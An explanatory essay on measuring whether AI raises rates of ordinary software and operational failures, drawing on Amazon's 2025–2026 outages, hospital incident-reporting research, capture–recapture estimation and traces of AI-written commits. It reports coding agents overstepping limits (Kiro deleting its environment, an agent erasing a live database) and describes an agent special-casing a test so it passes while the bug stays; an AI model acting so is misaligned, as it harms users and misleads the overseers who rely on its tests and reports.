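# Detecting a rise in small, ordinary failures caused by AI

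## Why a rise in ordinary failures is hard to see

AI systems now write computer code, run servers and draft records, and some of that work goes wrong. Most of the failures are of kinds that people caused long before AI, such as a bug, a wrong entry in a record, or a website that stops working after someone changes a setting. Investigations usually find familiar causes too. AI could therefore raise the number of failures considerably without anyone being able to show that it was responsible for a particular one. Detecting such a rise largely means counting failures. Factories developed much of the method, called statistical process control, to tell real changes in quality from chance, and hospitals have long collected reports of errors. Software is the best-documented case because programmers already record nearly every change they make.

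### Amazon's outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. During one of them, on March 5, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes Financial Times and CNBC reporting on internal documents. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of e-commerce systems, used a regular weekly meeting for a "deep dive" on the outages. In a briefing for the meeting, staff described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025 and named AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone deleted the reference to those changes before the meeting.

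*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one reached well beyond the part that broke. It lists "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor among several. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same material on novel uses of generative AI whose "safeguards are not yet fully established".

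Amazon replied on March 11 that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. It said that in the one incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the outages "separate, unrelated operational issues" and denied that it had brought in new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. The newsletter Last Week in AWS pointed out that this was the company's second public correction of the Financial Times in three weeks.

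Business Insider, also working from internal documents, had figures for two of the outages, as reported by NDTV. An incident on March 2, which Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to, led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The March 5 outage led to 6.3 million lost orders, and it followed a change released without the formal documentation and approval process. Presumably the March 2 incident is the one Amazon blamed on the wiki. If so, the two sides agree about the individual incidents more than it seemed from the headlines.

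They disagree about the trend. The staff briefing covered six months or more, while Amazon's reply covered a handful of outages in one week. Both accounts can be true, since four incidents in March can't show whether incidents had become more frequent since the previous summer. Calling the outages "unrelated" doesn't settle much either. If AI tools made many different ordinary mistakes slightly more likely, the resulting outages would have separate causes, just as they would if AI played no part in them.

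What counts as AI involvement is also somewhat unclear. A change is usually called AI-assisted if an AI system wrote all or part of it, regardless of who submitted it. That definition excludes work an engineer did by hand on an AI tool's advice, though most people would say that AI had contributed.

Weekly counts starting well before the third quarter of 2025 would have settled the dispute. Amazon would need to count the changes its engineers released, how many of those AI had helped to write, and how many in each group went on to cause an incident. A lasting rise in the overall incident rate would confirm the trend. To attribute the trend to AI, the company would also have to find a higher rate among AI-assisted changes than among human changes to similar systems, because the rise could have other causes. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January,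 as Roytburg notes, and losing experienced staff can also cause outages. Researchers have begun to make this kind of comparison on public code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compares how often AI-written changes need a follow-up fix with a human baseline. Amazon may well have the numbers to do the same, but it gave none in its reply.

Without them, commentators settled on an interpretation. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the outages as a lesson in what goes wrong with AI agents, and states the review requirement as fact, though Amazon denies it. Ginac (2026) is more careful in *Epistemological Debt*. He treats the causes as disputed and uses the case only to illustrate an argument.

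### From a change to a failure rate

Suppose a programmer at an online shop edits a few files to alter how the site calculates delivery dates. These edits are a change, and the record of them in the project's history is a commit. Most teams don't let her put the change live on her own authority, so she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared version of the code. A colleague reads it and either accepts it or asks for corrections. After the merge, the team releases the change to users. If the delivery dates are then wrong, the quickest remedy is often a revert, a change that undoes the earlier one.

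Coding agents now do much of this work. They are AI systems that edit code and run tools over many steps with little human direction, and they can both write a change and open the pull request for it. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study by Duma and colleagues that found no record of human review on 61.4% of agents' pull requests.

A failure is any outcome that needs correcting, from one wrong entry to an outage. An incident is a failure that reached users. A near miss is a failure caught before it reached users, as the wrong delivery dates would have been if the colleague had spotted them during review. The failure rate is the number of failures over a stated period divided by the number of opportunities, meaning occasions on which a failure could have occurred. For a programming team the natural opportunity is a change, while for a service that answers customers it might be a request.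 Many software teams track one version of this rate, the change failure rate, which is the share of changes released to users that then need an urgent repair, such as a fix or a return to the previous version.

### What an investigation can find

If 4 in every 100 changes failed before a team adopted AI and 5 in 100 fail now, the failure rate has risen by a quarter. An investigator who examines the five failures will find a cause for each, perhaps a missing check or a mistyped setting. Because the same kinds of mistakes caused failures before, the investigator can't identify any one of the five as the extra failure.

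A doctor faces the same difficulty with a smoker who has had a heart attack. Smoking raises the rate of heart attacks, but non-smokers have them too, and the blocked artery looks much the same. For a single case, the doctor can give only a probability that smoking was the cause. For each of the team's failures, the probability that AI was the cause is at least (5 − 4)/5, or 20%. It could be higher because AI may have prevented some of the old failures while adding new ones. If it prevented two and caused three, the rate would still go from 4 to 5 in 100, but AI would have caused three of the five.

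Amazon's earlier dispute with the Financial Times is an example of what a careful review finds. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and a 13-hour outage followed. Amazon blamed the outage on an engineer having broader permissions than expected. It called the involvement of AI a "coincidence" and wrote that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool".

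That is true, and the review was worth doing because it led to a concrete safeguard (mandatory peer review for access to live systems). But the finding is little evidence of whether AI tools make such events more frequent. Overly broad permissions are evidence about AI's role only to the extent that they are more common in failures that involve AI than in failures that don't. The AI Incident Database's *Kiro* page lists the outage as an AI incident and notes Amazon's objection, which is probably as much as anyone can do with a single case.

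Smaller cases follow the same pattern. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev's coding agent erased a live website and the database that held years of course material. The root cause was a small mistake in setting up a new laptop, a kind of mistake people made long before there were coding agents. It left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from the duplicates it was supposed to delete.

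Some failures can be traced to AI. Tufano and colleagues searched nearly four years of public activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, for commits in which developers blamed AI for the problem they were fixing. They checked the 914 matches by hand, added 299 conversations between developers and AI tools, and interviewed 20 people who use such tools. From these sources they identified 87 types of fault, including calls to functions that don't exist and placeholder values that nobody replaced. But the search could only find cases where a developer had already blamed AI in writing, so it is useful for learning what kinds of fault occur but not for estimating how often they do.

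*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) fits most of the bugs it found into Orthogonal Defect Classification, a scheme for sorting software defects that is decades older than AI coding tools. It could not sort individual bugs by a cause specific to AI, because the studies it reviewed rarely reported one. Faults peculiar to AI are probably also easier to catch. A call to a function that doesn't exist, for example, tends to fail immediately, often before release, so the faults that reach users may look more ordinary than the average fault AI systems produce.

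Even a thorough investigation of every failure would not show whether changes made with AI fail more often than others, because that also depends on how many of the successful changes involved AI. Amazon, for example, said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. If there were four incidents in total, one in four would be more than AI's share if AI has a part in 10% of all changes, but much less if it has a part in 80%, and four incidents are too few to support a conclusion in either case. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, which is a different quantity but suggests that AI's share of the work is not tiny. Nobody reviews the changes that went fine, and often nobody knows which of them AI helped to write. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes AI-written and human-written code as interleaved, with the use of AI not always on record.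 This is the argument for provenance labels, which are stored marks of who or what produced a piece of work.

### Counts and rates

Amazon did make one claim about a rate, which is the kind of claim needed to detect a rise in failures. After the reports on the December outage, a spokesperson told The Register that the company had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", a remark quoted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. How strong this is as evidence depends on whether anyone at Amazon had looked for an increase, and on what they divided the number of incidents by.

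The number of failures and the failure rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose a team used to release 1,000 changes a month and 4% failed, which made 40 failures. With AI, it releases 2,500 changes a month and only 3% fail, which makes 75. Each change is less likely to fail, but users run into nearly twice as many failures. Conversely, if the team had slowed to 600 changes a month and 6% had failed, it would have had 36 failures, and a manager who watched only the count would have reported an improvement even though each change was more likely to fail.

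Whether the total or the rate matters more depends on the decision. The total matters to customers who cannot check out and to the engineers who get up at night to make repairs. A team that can cope with 50 failures a month is in trouble at 75, however low its failure rate. The rate matters when judging whether AI does the work more or less reliably than people do. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026), was making this comparison when he said that the "bar for AI code is the human error rate". A company could sensibly conclude from the first example both that AI has improved its changes and that it should release fewer of them.

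Dividing failures by the number of changes can also mislead, because changes vary in size. Suppose programmers used to deliver a feature as one change with a 4% chance of failure, and agents now deliver it as five smaller changes with a 1% chance each. The failure rate per change has fallen by three quarters. But if the five changes fail independently, the chance that something goes wrong with the feature has risen from 4% to about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵).

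A failure rate also doesn't cover everything that might get worse. Ginac argues that fewer people understand a system when AI writes its code, and he predicts that teams will take longer to diagnose failures while the defect rate stays the same. Nobody has tested this prediction yet, but if it is right, a team that records only how often things fail will miss the effect.

Companies know much more about output than about its consequences. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that reviews code with AI, told Nolan that a rise in throughput is "very easy to measure" but that the causes of what happens afterwards are not. In October 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline for the company's software engineers, under which the outcome matters most, not the choice of tools. That seems a fair way to judge an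 engineer, but a company has to track both tools and outcomes to find out whether one affects the other.

### How much chance alone can do

Even with a sound denominator, a failure rate varies by chance when nothing has changed. A team that releases 500 changes a week, each with a 4% chance of failing, will average 20 failures a week. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4. Roughly 95% of weeks will fall within two standard deviations of the average, so any count between about 11 and 29 is unremarkable. Control charts include limits of this kind around a rate.

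If the true rate then rises to 5%, the average week has 25 failures, which is well inside the old range. Before the rise, about one week in seven already had 25 or more. After it, only about one week in six will have more than 29. A manager who looks at each week separately will usually conclude, correctly, that it was not unusual, and so will miss the trend.

Counting failures over a longer period makes the rise much easier to see. Over ten weeks the team releases 5,000 changes. At the old rate it should expect 200 failures, give or take about 28. At the new rate it should expect 250, a total that chance would hardly ever produce at the old rate. This assumes that the team knows the old rate well and that nothing else changed in the meantime. It also assumes a large team. One that releases 20 changes a week would need almost five years to reach 5,000, and would have changed its AI tools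 many times by then. Real failures also tend to cluster, because one weak component can spoil several changes at once, so the true spread is usually wider than the formula gives.

A rise in severe incidents is even harder to see because they are rarer. If a company averaged one a week, and the incidents were independent, it would have four or more in about 2% of weeks, or about one week a year. Amazon's normal rate may be quite different, but a single bad week is weak evidence that anything has changed.

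Detecting a small rise therefore takes several steps. People have to notice failures and report them, and someone must already have recorded which changes AI helped write. Engineers then have to trace each failure to the change that caused it, so that analysts can chart the failure rate, rule out chance, and compare AI-assisted work with human work of similar difficulty. If one organization has too few failures to show a rise, several have to pool their records, which they can do only if they recorded the same things from the start.

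## Incident and near-miss reporting: lessons from medicine

For decades, hospitals have asked staff to report failures, and researchers have checked the reports against patients' medical records. In the two most direct comparisons, staff had reported about 1% of the cases in which care harmed a patient in one and about 14% in the other. When reporting is that rare, the number of reports depends heavily on how willing people are to report, so the number can rise while care gets safer or stay flat while care gets worse. Programmers leave failures unreported for some of the same reasons that nurses do.

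### From the event to the review

*Fix and forget or fix and report* (Hewitt and Chreim, 2015) describes the incident reporting system at a teaching hospital in Ontario. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug can open a form on any networked device, enter the patient's record number and write down what happened. A clinical manager then investigates on the ward, a physician judges whether the patient came to harm, and another group of reviewers looks for problems that affect the whole hospital.

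*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, reproduces a typical incident report. A patient got up without help, fell in the bathroom and hurt her ribs. Someone logged the fall five minutes later, with entries for the type of injury, the patient's mental state and whether equipment or medication had contributed.

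Reviewers also classify each event. Under the Canadian definitions that Hewitt and Chreim use, a near miss is an event that never reached the patient, and a "no-harm incident" is an error that reached the patient but did no noticeable harm. Many researchers call both near misses. US hospitals often grade harm on a lettered scale from E (temporary harm that needed treatment) to I (death).

Of the 40 reports that HHS OIG traced, 11 had gone into a department's own log, such as one for skin wounds, and the hospital's central safety staff usually saw only a periodic summary of that log. A small rise spread across several logs would be easy to miss.

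### Do near misses and harm have the same causes?

A hospital that learns only from injuries learns slowly, and only after someone has been hurt. Near misses are more common. If both have the same causes, studying near misses lets the hospital remove a cause before it does harm, and also gives it more events to count.

In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't get the warning. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots of any airline since 1976.

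Medical researchers often assume that this case is typical. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), for example, state in *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* that near misses often have the same root causes as harm, but they don't test this claim. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and wrote in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers later drew these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that cutting the accidents at the bottom would cut the deaths at the top in proportion.

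Critics object that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his records are no longer available, and that the ratio varies widely with the type of accident. A fall from a roof is far more likely to kill someone than a cut from a kitchen knife. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low injury rate before an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. The injury rate mostly reflected everyday accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with the cause of the explosion, a tower overfilled with flammable liquid.

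But Heinrich's ratio can be wrong even if near misses and injuries share causes. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested for shared causes in 2004 using confidential reports from British railways. Only 3 of 21 types of cause accounted for significantly different shares of the near misses, the cases of damage, and the injuries and deaths. This is decent evidence of shared causes on railways, though staff had chosen what to report, and some real differences may not have reached statistical significance.

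Even where near misses and harmful incidents have overlapping causes, the total number of near misses can be a poor guide to harm. A hospital might have 900 near misses a year of a common kind, with one case of harm for every 1,000, and 100 of a rarer kind, with one for every 20. It would expect about 5.9 cases of harm a year, 5 of them from the rarer kind. Halving the common kind would cut near misses by 45% but harm by only about 8%. The same could happen with AI-written code, where calls to nonexistent functions would produce many near misses and few outages.

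Near-miss counts are also hard to interpret because most near misses are errors that someone caught. If pharmacists start to check prescriptions more carefully, near misses go up and harm goes down. It is therefore more useful to count each type of near miss separately and compare it with harm of the same type than to add all near misses into a single total.

### How much goes unreported

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 patient records. The records came from a random sample of adults admitted in October 2004 to three US hospitals with well-established safety programs.

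One method used the hospitals' own voluntary reports, and another was an automated search of the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge. For the third, nurses and pharmacists read each patient's record for "triggers", which are signs that something may have gone wrong, such as an antidote, an abnormal lab result or an order to stop a drug. When they found a trigger, they checked whether the patient had been harmed, and a physician had to confirm any harm they found.

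Of the 393 cases of harm the three methods detected, record review with the trigger tool accounted for 354, discharge codes for 35 and voluntary reports for 4. At one hospital, a separate team reviewed everything on file about the same patients. The reporting system had identified none of the patients this team found had been harmed.

The institute that developed the trigger tool paid for part of the study, and all its authors had ties to the institute, so they had a stake in the result. The study's broad definition of harm also included complications nobody could have prevented, which some people would not expect to be reported. Still, a narrower definition would have to exclude most of the 393 cases before 4 reports looked like good coverage.

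The HHS inspector general's study, which used a national sample, is probably better evidence. Nurses and then physicians reviewed the records of 780 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, who had left the hospital in October 2008. They found 302 cases of harm. The investigators then described each case to the hospital and asked whether anyone had reported it. Hospitals answered for 293 cases and had reports for 40. From this, the inspector general estimated that reporting systems captured 14% of harm. Without the 11 reports in departmental logs, the share would be about 10%. Some reports may have gone missing in the two years before the investigators asked.

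Staff at these hospitals had reported only 2 of the 18 cases that ended in death or permanent disability. They had reported every fall, a type of harm that hospitals train staff to report, but only 1 of 17 problems with catheters. Judging by the reports alone, falls would have seemed a much larger part of the problem than they were.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 cases (35%) and missed 49%, with the rest unclear. The 35% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because the new study also counted cases that hospitals had found by means other than staff reports. Most of the 94 came from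 reviews of medical records or live monitoring of patients, so the increase doesn't show that staff had become more willing to report. Hospitals were again no more likely to have captured severe harm than temporary harm.

Near misses are harder to study because they leave fewer traces in medical records. Li and colleagues surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at a two-campus Chinese hospital. In the previous 12 months, 70.5% had seen at least one near miss, most often a mismatch in the count of instruments, sponges or needles. Of those nurses, 30.8% had formally reported at least one.

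The 30.8% is a share of nurses. The share of near misses they reported must be lower, because a nurse who saw six and reported one still counts as a reporter. The survey recorded numbers only in bands, such as 2–5, but taking the middle of each band suggests that nurses reported roughly one in five of the near misses they saw. This estimate is rough because it relies on memory and two nurses may have seen the same event.

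Reporting also depends on who does the work. For *Medical Error Reporting among healthcare workers in a Kenyan tertiary level hospital*, Okutoyi, Godia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 372 staff about the previous two years. Among those who had come across an error, 73% of nurses but only 24% of doctors had used the official form at least once. If such a hospital moved a task from nurses to doctors, error reports about it would probably fall even if the doctors made as many mistakes.

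### Fixing and forgetting

Hewitt and Chreim interviewed 40 people in the Ontario hospital's department of general internal medicine about problems that staff can solve on the spot. One, a nurse educator, remembered a batch of alcohol swabs that had dried out. Nurses would open five or six until they found a wet one, then carry on with their work. Eventually someone asked why all the swabs were dry.

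Most people in the interviews preferred to fix a problem and forget it. Some thought a near miss didn't deserve a report because nobody was harmed. A nurse who picks up the wrong bag of fluid, notices and puts it back is supposed to file a report, but as one interviewee said, "we would drown in paperwork if we did that". Others saw the problem as a one-off that concerned only their own patient. In one case, staff injected fast-acting insulin instead of slow-acting insulin, found that the patient's blood sugar was fine and saw no need to report it.

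People also stopped noticing problems that came up constantly. Requests for X-rays and scans went missing so often that doctors delivered them by hand, and nobody reported the losses. In the inspector general's study, administrators thought that 8% of all the cases of harm had gone unreported because harm of that kind "occurs frequently in hospitals".

People report what surprises them, and a failure becomes less surprising as it becomes more common. This makes a rise hard to detect from reports. A new kind of error might prompt several reports in its first month and none a year later, when it happens every day.

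The nurses in the Chinese survey also gave more practical reasons for not reporting. Fear of blame kept 63% from reporting and lack of time 57%, and only 23% agreed that they got feedback after a report. Nurses who found the system easy to use and worthwhile were much more likely to have reported something. Better forms and quicker feedback may well produce more reports, but a survey taken at one time can't rule out that nurses reported first and came to think well of the system afterward.

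### More reports, fewer events

All of this comes down to a simple formula:

reports = events × probability of reporting

Say a hospital has 200 harmful events in a year and staff report 10% of them, or 20. The next year it runs a campaign to encourage reporting. Events fall to 180 and staff report 15% of them, or 27. Harmful events have fallen by 10%, but reports have risen by 35%. In the inspector general's interviews, 10 of 34 hospital administrators mentioned that reports were sometimes hard to interpret, for instance because an increase could mean either more events or better reporting.

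For anyone trying to detect a rise caused by AI, the opposite case is more worrying. If events rise from 200 one year to 250 the next, while the share that staff report falls from 10% to 8%, there will be 20 reports in both years. A drop of two percentage points is enough to hide a 25% rise, and it could easily happen when staff are busy or have become used to a problem. If staff reported 90% of events, the same two-point drop would reduce the number of reports by only about 2%.

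More reports don't correct the error, because it isn't random. A national database of reports on faulty medical devices has the same weakness as one hospital's files. Deaths are an exception because hospitals record them whether or not anyone volunteers a report, so surgeons can chart deaths after operations fairly reliably.

AI could easily change the share of failures that people report as well as the number that occur. A company nervous about a new AI tool may ask staff to report every mistake the tool makes, and then AI will look worse than people whose mistakes nobody was watching for. If staff expect blame for trusting the tool, they could report fewer of its mistakes, which would make AI look better than it is.

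### Counting without volunteers

The most direct remedy is to examine a random sample of the work, whether or not anyone has complained about it. Both of the inspector general's studies started with random samples. They found harm among 27% of Medicare patients in October 2008 and, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), 25% in October 2018. These rates don't depend on how often staff report harm. But reading records thoroughly is expensive, so each sample had fewer than 800 patients. Even if the reviewers applied the same standards both times, chance alone could produce a difference of about four percentage points, so a rise from 25% to 31% would be distinguishable from chance but a rise to 27% would not.

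Triggers reduce the amount of reading, since reviewers scan for certain signs and study only the records that contain one. Software can do part of the scanning. Triggers exist outside medicine too. In a programming team, a revert or a late-night emergency release would be a good reason to look more closely at the change behind it.

But reviewers can find only what someone wrote down. *Patient safety in primary care* (Kavanagh and Cormier, 2023) summarizes a study in which researchers interviewed 228 patients. Only 55% of the harmful events they described were in their medical records, and none were in the hospital's reporting system. Fewer than 20 patients had experienced harm, so the 55% is imprecise, but it suggests that record review also misses a good deal of harm.

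A method called capture–recapture can estimate how many events every source has missed. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and see what fraction of it has marks. For failures, the two batches are two lists from different sources. If one list has *a* entries, the other has *b*, and *m* entries are on both, the estimated total is

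*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose, for example, that staff report 30 failures, reviewers of the records find 100, and 15 failures are on both lists. The reviewers found half of the failures that staff reported. If they also found half of the failures that staff didn't report, their 100 would be half of the total, which would be 30 × 100 / 15 = 200. The two lists contain 115 different failures, so 85 would be on neither.

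The overlap also gives an estimate of the probability that staff report a failure. They had reported 15 of the 100 failures the reviewers found, or 15%. A hospital that repeats the review every year can use each year's estimate to correct its count of reports. In the earlier example, dividing 27 reports by 15% gives the true figure of 180 events.

The estimate is accurate only if the two sources are independent. In practice, a serious failure is probably more likely both to prompt a report and to leave traces in the record, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With 25 failures on both lists instead of 15, the estimate would be only 120. The method also can't account for failures that no source could have picked up, such as the wrong bag of fluid that a nurse puts back. And it needs a reasonable number of matches. The three counts by Classen and colleagues add up to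 exactly 393, so they have no overlap and the method can't be used on them.

Airlines have gone furthest in detecting problems without relying on anyone to report them. Many routinely download data from ordinary flights and use software to flag any that exceeded set limits, such as by approaching too fast or too high, or landing too hard. The airline learns of these events even if the pilots didn't report or notice them, and because it knows how many flights it checked, it can calculate how often they happen.

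Flight data software flags only events that someone has defined in advance, and the data doesn't show why a crew came in too fast, so airlines still collect pilots' reports. NASA warns users of its reporting system not to use the number of reports to estimate how often something happens.

### What reports are good for

Reports are much better at showing what can go wrong than how often it does. Administrators told the inspector general that they valued staff accounts mainly for detail about the patient, the circumstances and the likely causes. A single report can be enough to act on. For example, one physician in Ontario wanted colleagues to report when patients with the same last name were in neighboring beds, a danger that a hospital can recognize without statistics.

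*An analysis of near misses identified by anesthesia providers* (Lipshutz, Caldwell and colleagues, 2015) describes a system in San Francisco that keeps reporting as easy as possible. Anesthesia staff fill in an anonymous web form with a short description and check boxes for likely causes. In three years they submitted 1,811 near misses from one medical center, fewer than 3 for every 100 cases. In one report, a person on call had checked the video devices that help doctors insert breathing tubes. One intensive care unit's device was missing, another's had a cord that couldn't plug into the machine, and a third's had no handles. These faults wouldn't have shown up in a count of injuries until someone needed the equipment. Because the reports were anonymous, the researchers couldn't go back and verify them.

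Hospitals often make little use of the reports they get. In the inspector general's first study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 cases of harm that staff had reported, and 5 led to a change in policy or practice. They did not investigate the other 12 because they thought these were isolated events unlikely to happen again. Each of those judgments may have been reasonable, but a hospital that reviews one case at a time will keep making the same judgment even if such cases become more common. Similarly, Amazon's reply that its outages were unrelated does not rule out a rise in outages.

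### Developers and agents that fix and forget

A programmer who gets a faulty function from an AI assistant usually asks again or corrects it by hand, then moves on. As with the nurse and the dry swabs, nobody was hurt, the fix took a minute, and reporting the problem would take longer than fixing it did.

Coding agents do the same thing on a larger scale. An agent typically writes some code, runs the tests, reads the error message, edits the code and tries again until the error is gone. The change it submits can look equally clean after one attempt or fifteen. Agents have no reason to fear blame or save time on paperwork, but they usually won't report mistakes they've corrected unless they're set up to. One advantage they have over nurses is that software can log every attempt automatically.

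Retrying can also remove an error message without removing its cause. If a test fails because the program confuses two time zones, an agent might add a special case for the date in the test. The test then passes, but customers in other time zones still get the wrong delivery date.

The lost near misses matter even when the number of failures that reach users stays constant. Suppose the people on a team used to make 10 errors per 100 changes and caught 60% of them before release, so 4 reached users. With agents there are 20 errors per 100 changes, but the agents and their tests catch 80%, so 4 still reach users. The team now depends much more on its checks, because 8 errors per 100 changes would reach users if the checks went back to catching 60%. It won't notice this change if it counts only the failures users see.

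## Recording which changes AI had a hand in

Even if a team counts every failure, it can't tell whether AI-assisted changes fail more often unless it knows which changes were AI-assisted. In public code, nobody can fully reconstruct this afterward. The most obvious trace is a commit made under an AI tool's own account, but such commits make up only about 3% of those that researchers have detected from one popular coding agent. Researchers usually count unlabeled changes as human, which tends to hide any difference between AI and human work and can even reverse it. Labeling changes at the time of the work is much safer, but a team first has to decide what the label should cover.

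### What "AI-caused" can mean

Suppose the online shop's delivery dates are wrong again. An AI system may have written the faulty change, or a programmer may have written it and an AI reviewer approved it without noticing the fault. It's also possible that the code was fine but an agent that looks after the servers loaded an old list of public holidays, which would be a mistake in operating the system, like Kiro's at AWS.

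These cases need different denominators. The team should divide faults in AI-written code by the number of changes AI wrote, faults that an AI reviewer missed by the number of changes it reviewed, and operating mistakes by the number of operations. One AI system may review what another wrote, so a change can belong to more than one of these groups, and a single yes-or-no "AI" label would mix them together.

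AI can also contribute to a failure without changing the system that fails. If an AI tool finds 50 security flaws in the shop's software, the programmers may hurry to fix them all before attackers find them too, and test each fix less than usual. If one of the fixes breaks the checkout, a label for AI-written code would miss AI's role, because people wrote, reviewed and released the fix.

### The outages of November 2026

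This indirect kind of cause became a political issue in the United States after a series of outages between November 12 and 17, 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency among those affected. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network also stopped takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours. The government and several companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages.

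The NSA said that its network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems failed to come back up after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. AI had helped to find those flaws. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation.

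The evidence about the banks is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun story based on three anonymous sources, who said that bank executives had privately blamed the outages on hurried fixes to flaws that AI had found. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the bank outages to botched patches, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a software bug. Apple blamed an internal update, which may or may not have been a security fix.

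Microsoft said that its Microsoft 365 outage did not stem from "AI / agents". Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that made servers stop responding under heavy load. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the defect to an update for the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365. The update passed its load tests, but Microsoft had run these mainly on weaker machines, where the problem was less severe. In November, extra traffic from Teams reached the servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

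Microsoft's denial covers AI-written code and mistakes by agents. It doesn't clearly cover indirect causes, such as a rushed fix for a flaw that AI found, because the company hasn't said what the July update was meant to fix. There is no evidence that the update was such a fix, but an outside observer can't rule that out.

Even if each fix is as reliable as before, more fixes mean more failures. Stanciuc notes that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important at a company, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such failure is then about 16% for a company that installs 170 fixes and about 75% for one that installs 1,400. In practice, the failure rate per fix may also have risen. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance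 told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

In *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, Starks (2026) describes a congressional hearing at which Clayton called the outages "unrelated" and Representative James Walkinshaw replied that they were "not coincidences". Both could be right, as with Amazon's outages. Most labeling schemes count a patch that a person wrote in a hurry as human work, even if AI found the vulnerability. If such patches fail often, they raise the failure rate for human changes and make AI-written code look better by comparison. To catch this effect, a team has to record why it made each change, including whether AI found the problem.

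### Traces in the code history

Researchers have had to rely on whatever traces AI tools leave to identify AI-written code. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for four kinds of trace in an archive of more than 180 million repositories, each holding a project's code and its history.

Some agents commit under their own bot account, with a fixed name and email address. Others leave a signature in the commit message, such as "Generated by Replit", which appeared in 385,668 commits in the archive's December 2024 snapshot. The tool Aider adds its name in parentheses after the developer's, and a search for this tag found 355 developers with 25,215 commits. Some projects also keep a configuration file of instructions for an agent alongside their code. This file shows that someone set up the agent, but not which commits it wrote. GitHub Copilot configuration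 files appeared in 92,276 projects, but Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

The choice of trace can greatly change how many AI commits a search finds. In the data up to late 2025, all methods together detected 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's agent. A search for its bot account alone found 28,154 (3.3%). Most of the rest had a signature in the commit message, often naming Claude as a co-author.

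The real number is probably higher, and capture–recapture gives a rough estimate. Of the 28,154 bot-account commits, 21,971 (78%) also had a message signature. If the signature search found 78% of all Claude Code commits, the total would be about 1.1 million. But someone who doesn't want to disclose using AI can avoid both traces, so the two searches aren't independent and the estimate could be much too low.

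The searches also pick up some commits that AI had nothing to do with. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand and found that every bot-account match was correct, but they could confirm only 75% of the message signatures in the 2025 data, which covered several agents, and about 90% in the 2026 data. Searches by author name sometimes found people named Claude.

Pull requests and commits give almost opposite pictures of which agents people use. AIDev, a separate dataset, lists 814,522 pull requests by OpenAI's agent Codex but only 5,137 by Claude Code. The search of commits found 850,157 by Claude Code but only 843 by Codex. The two sources cover somewhat different periods, but the difference is far too small to explain this.

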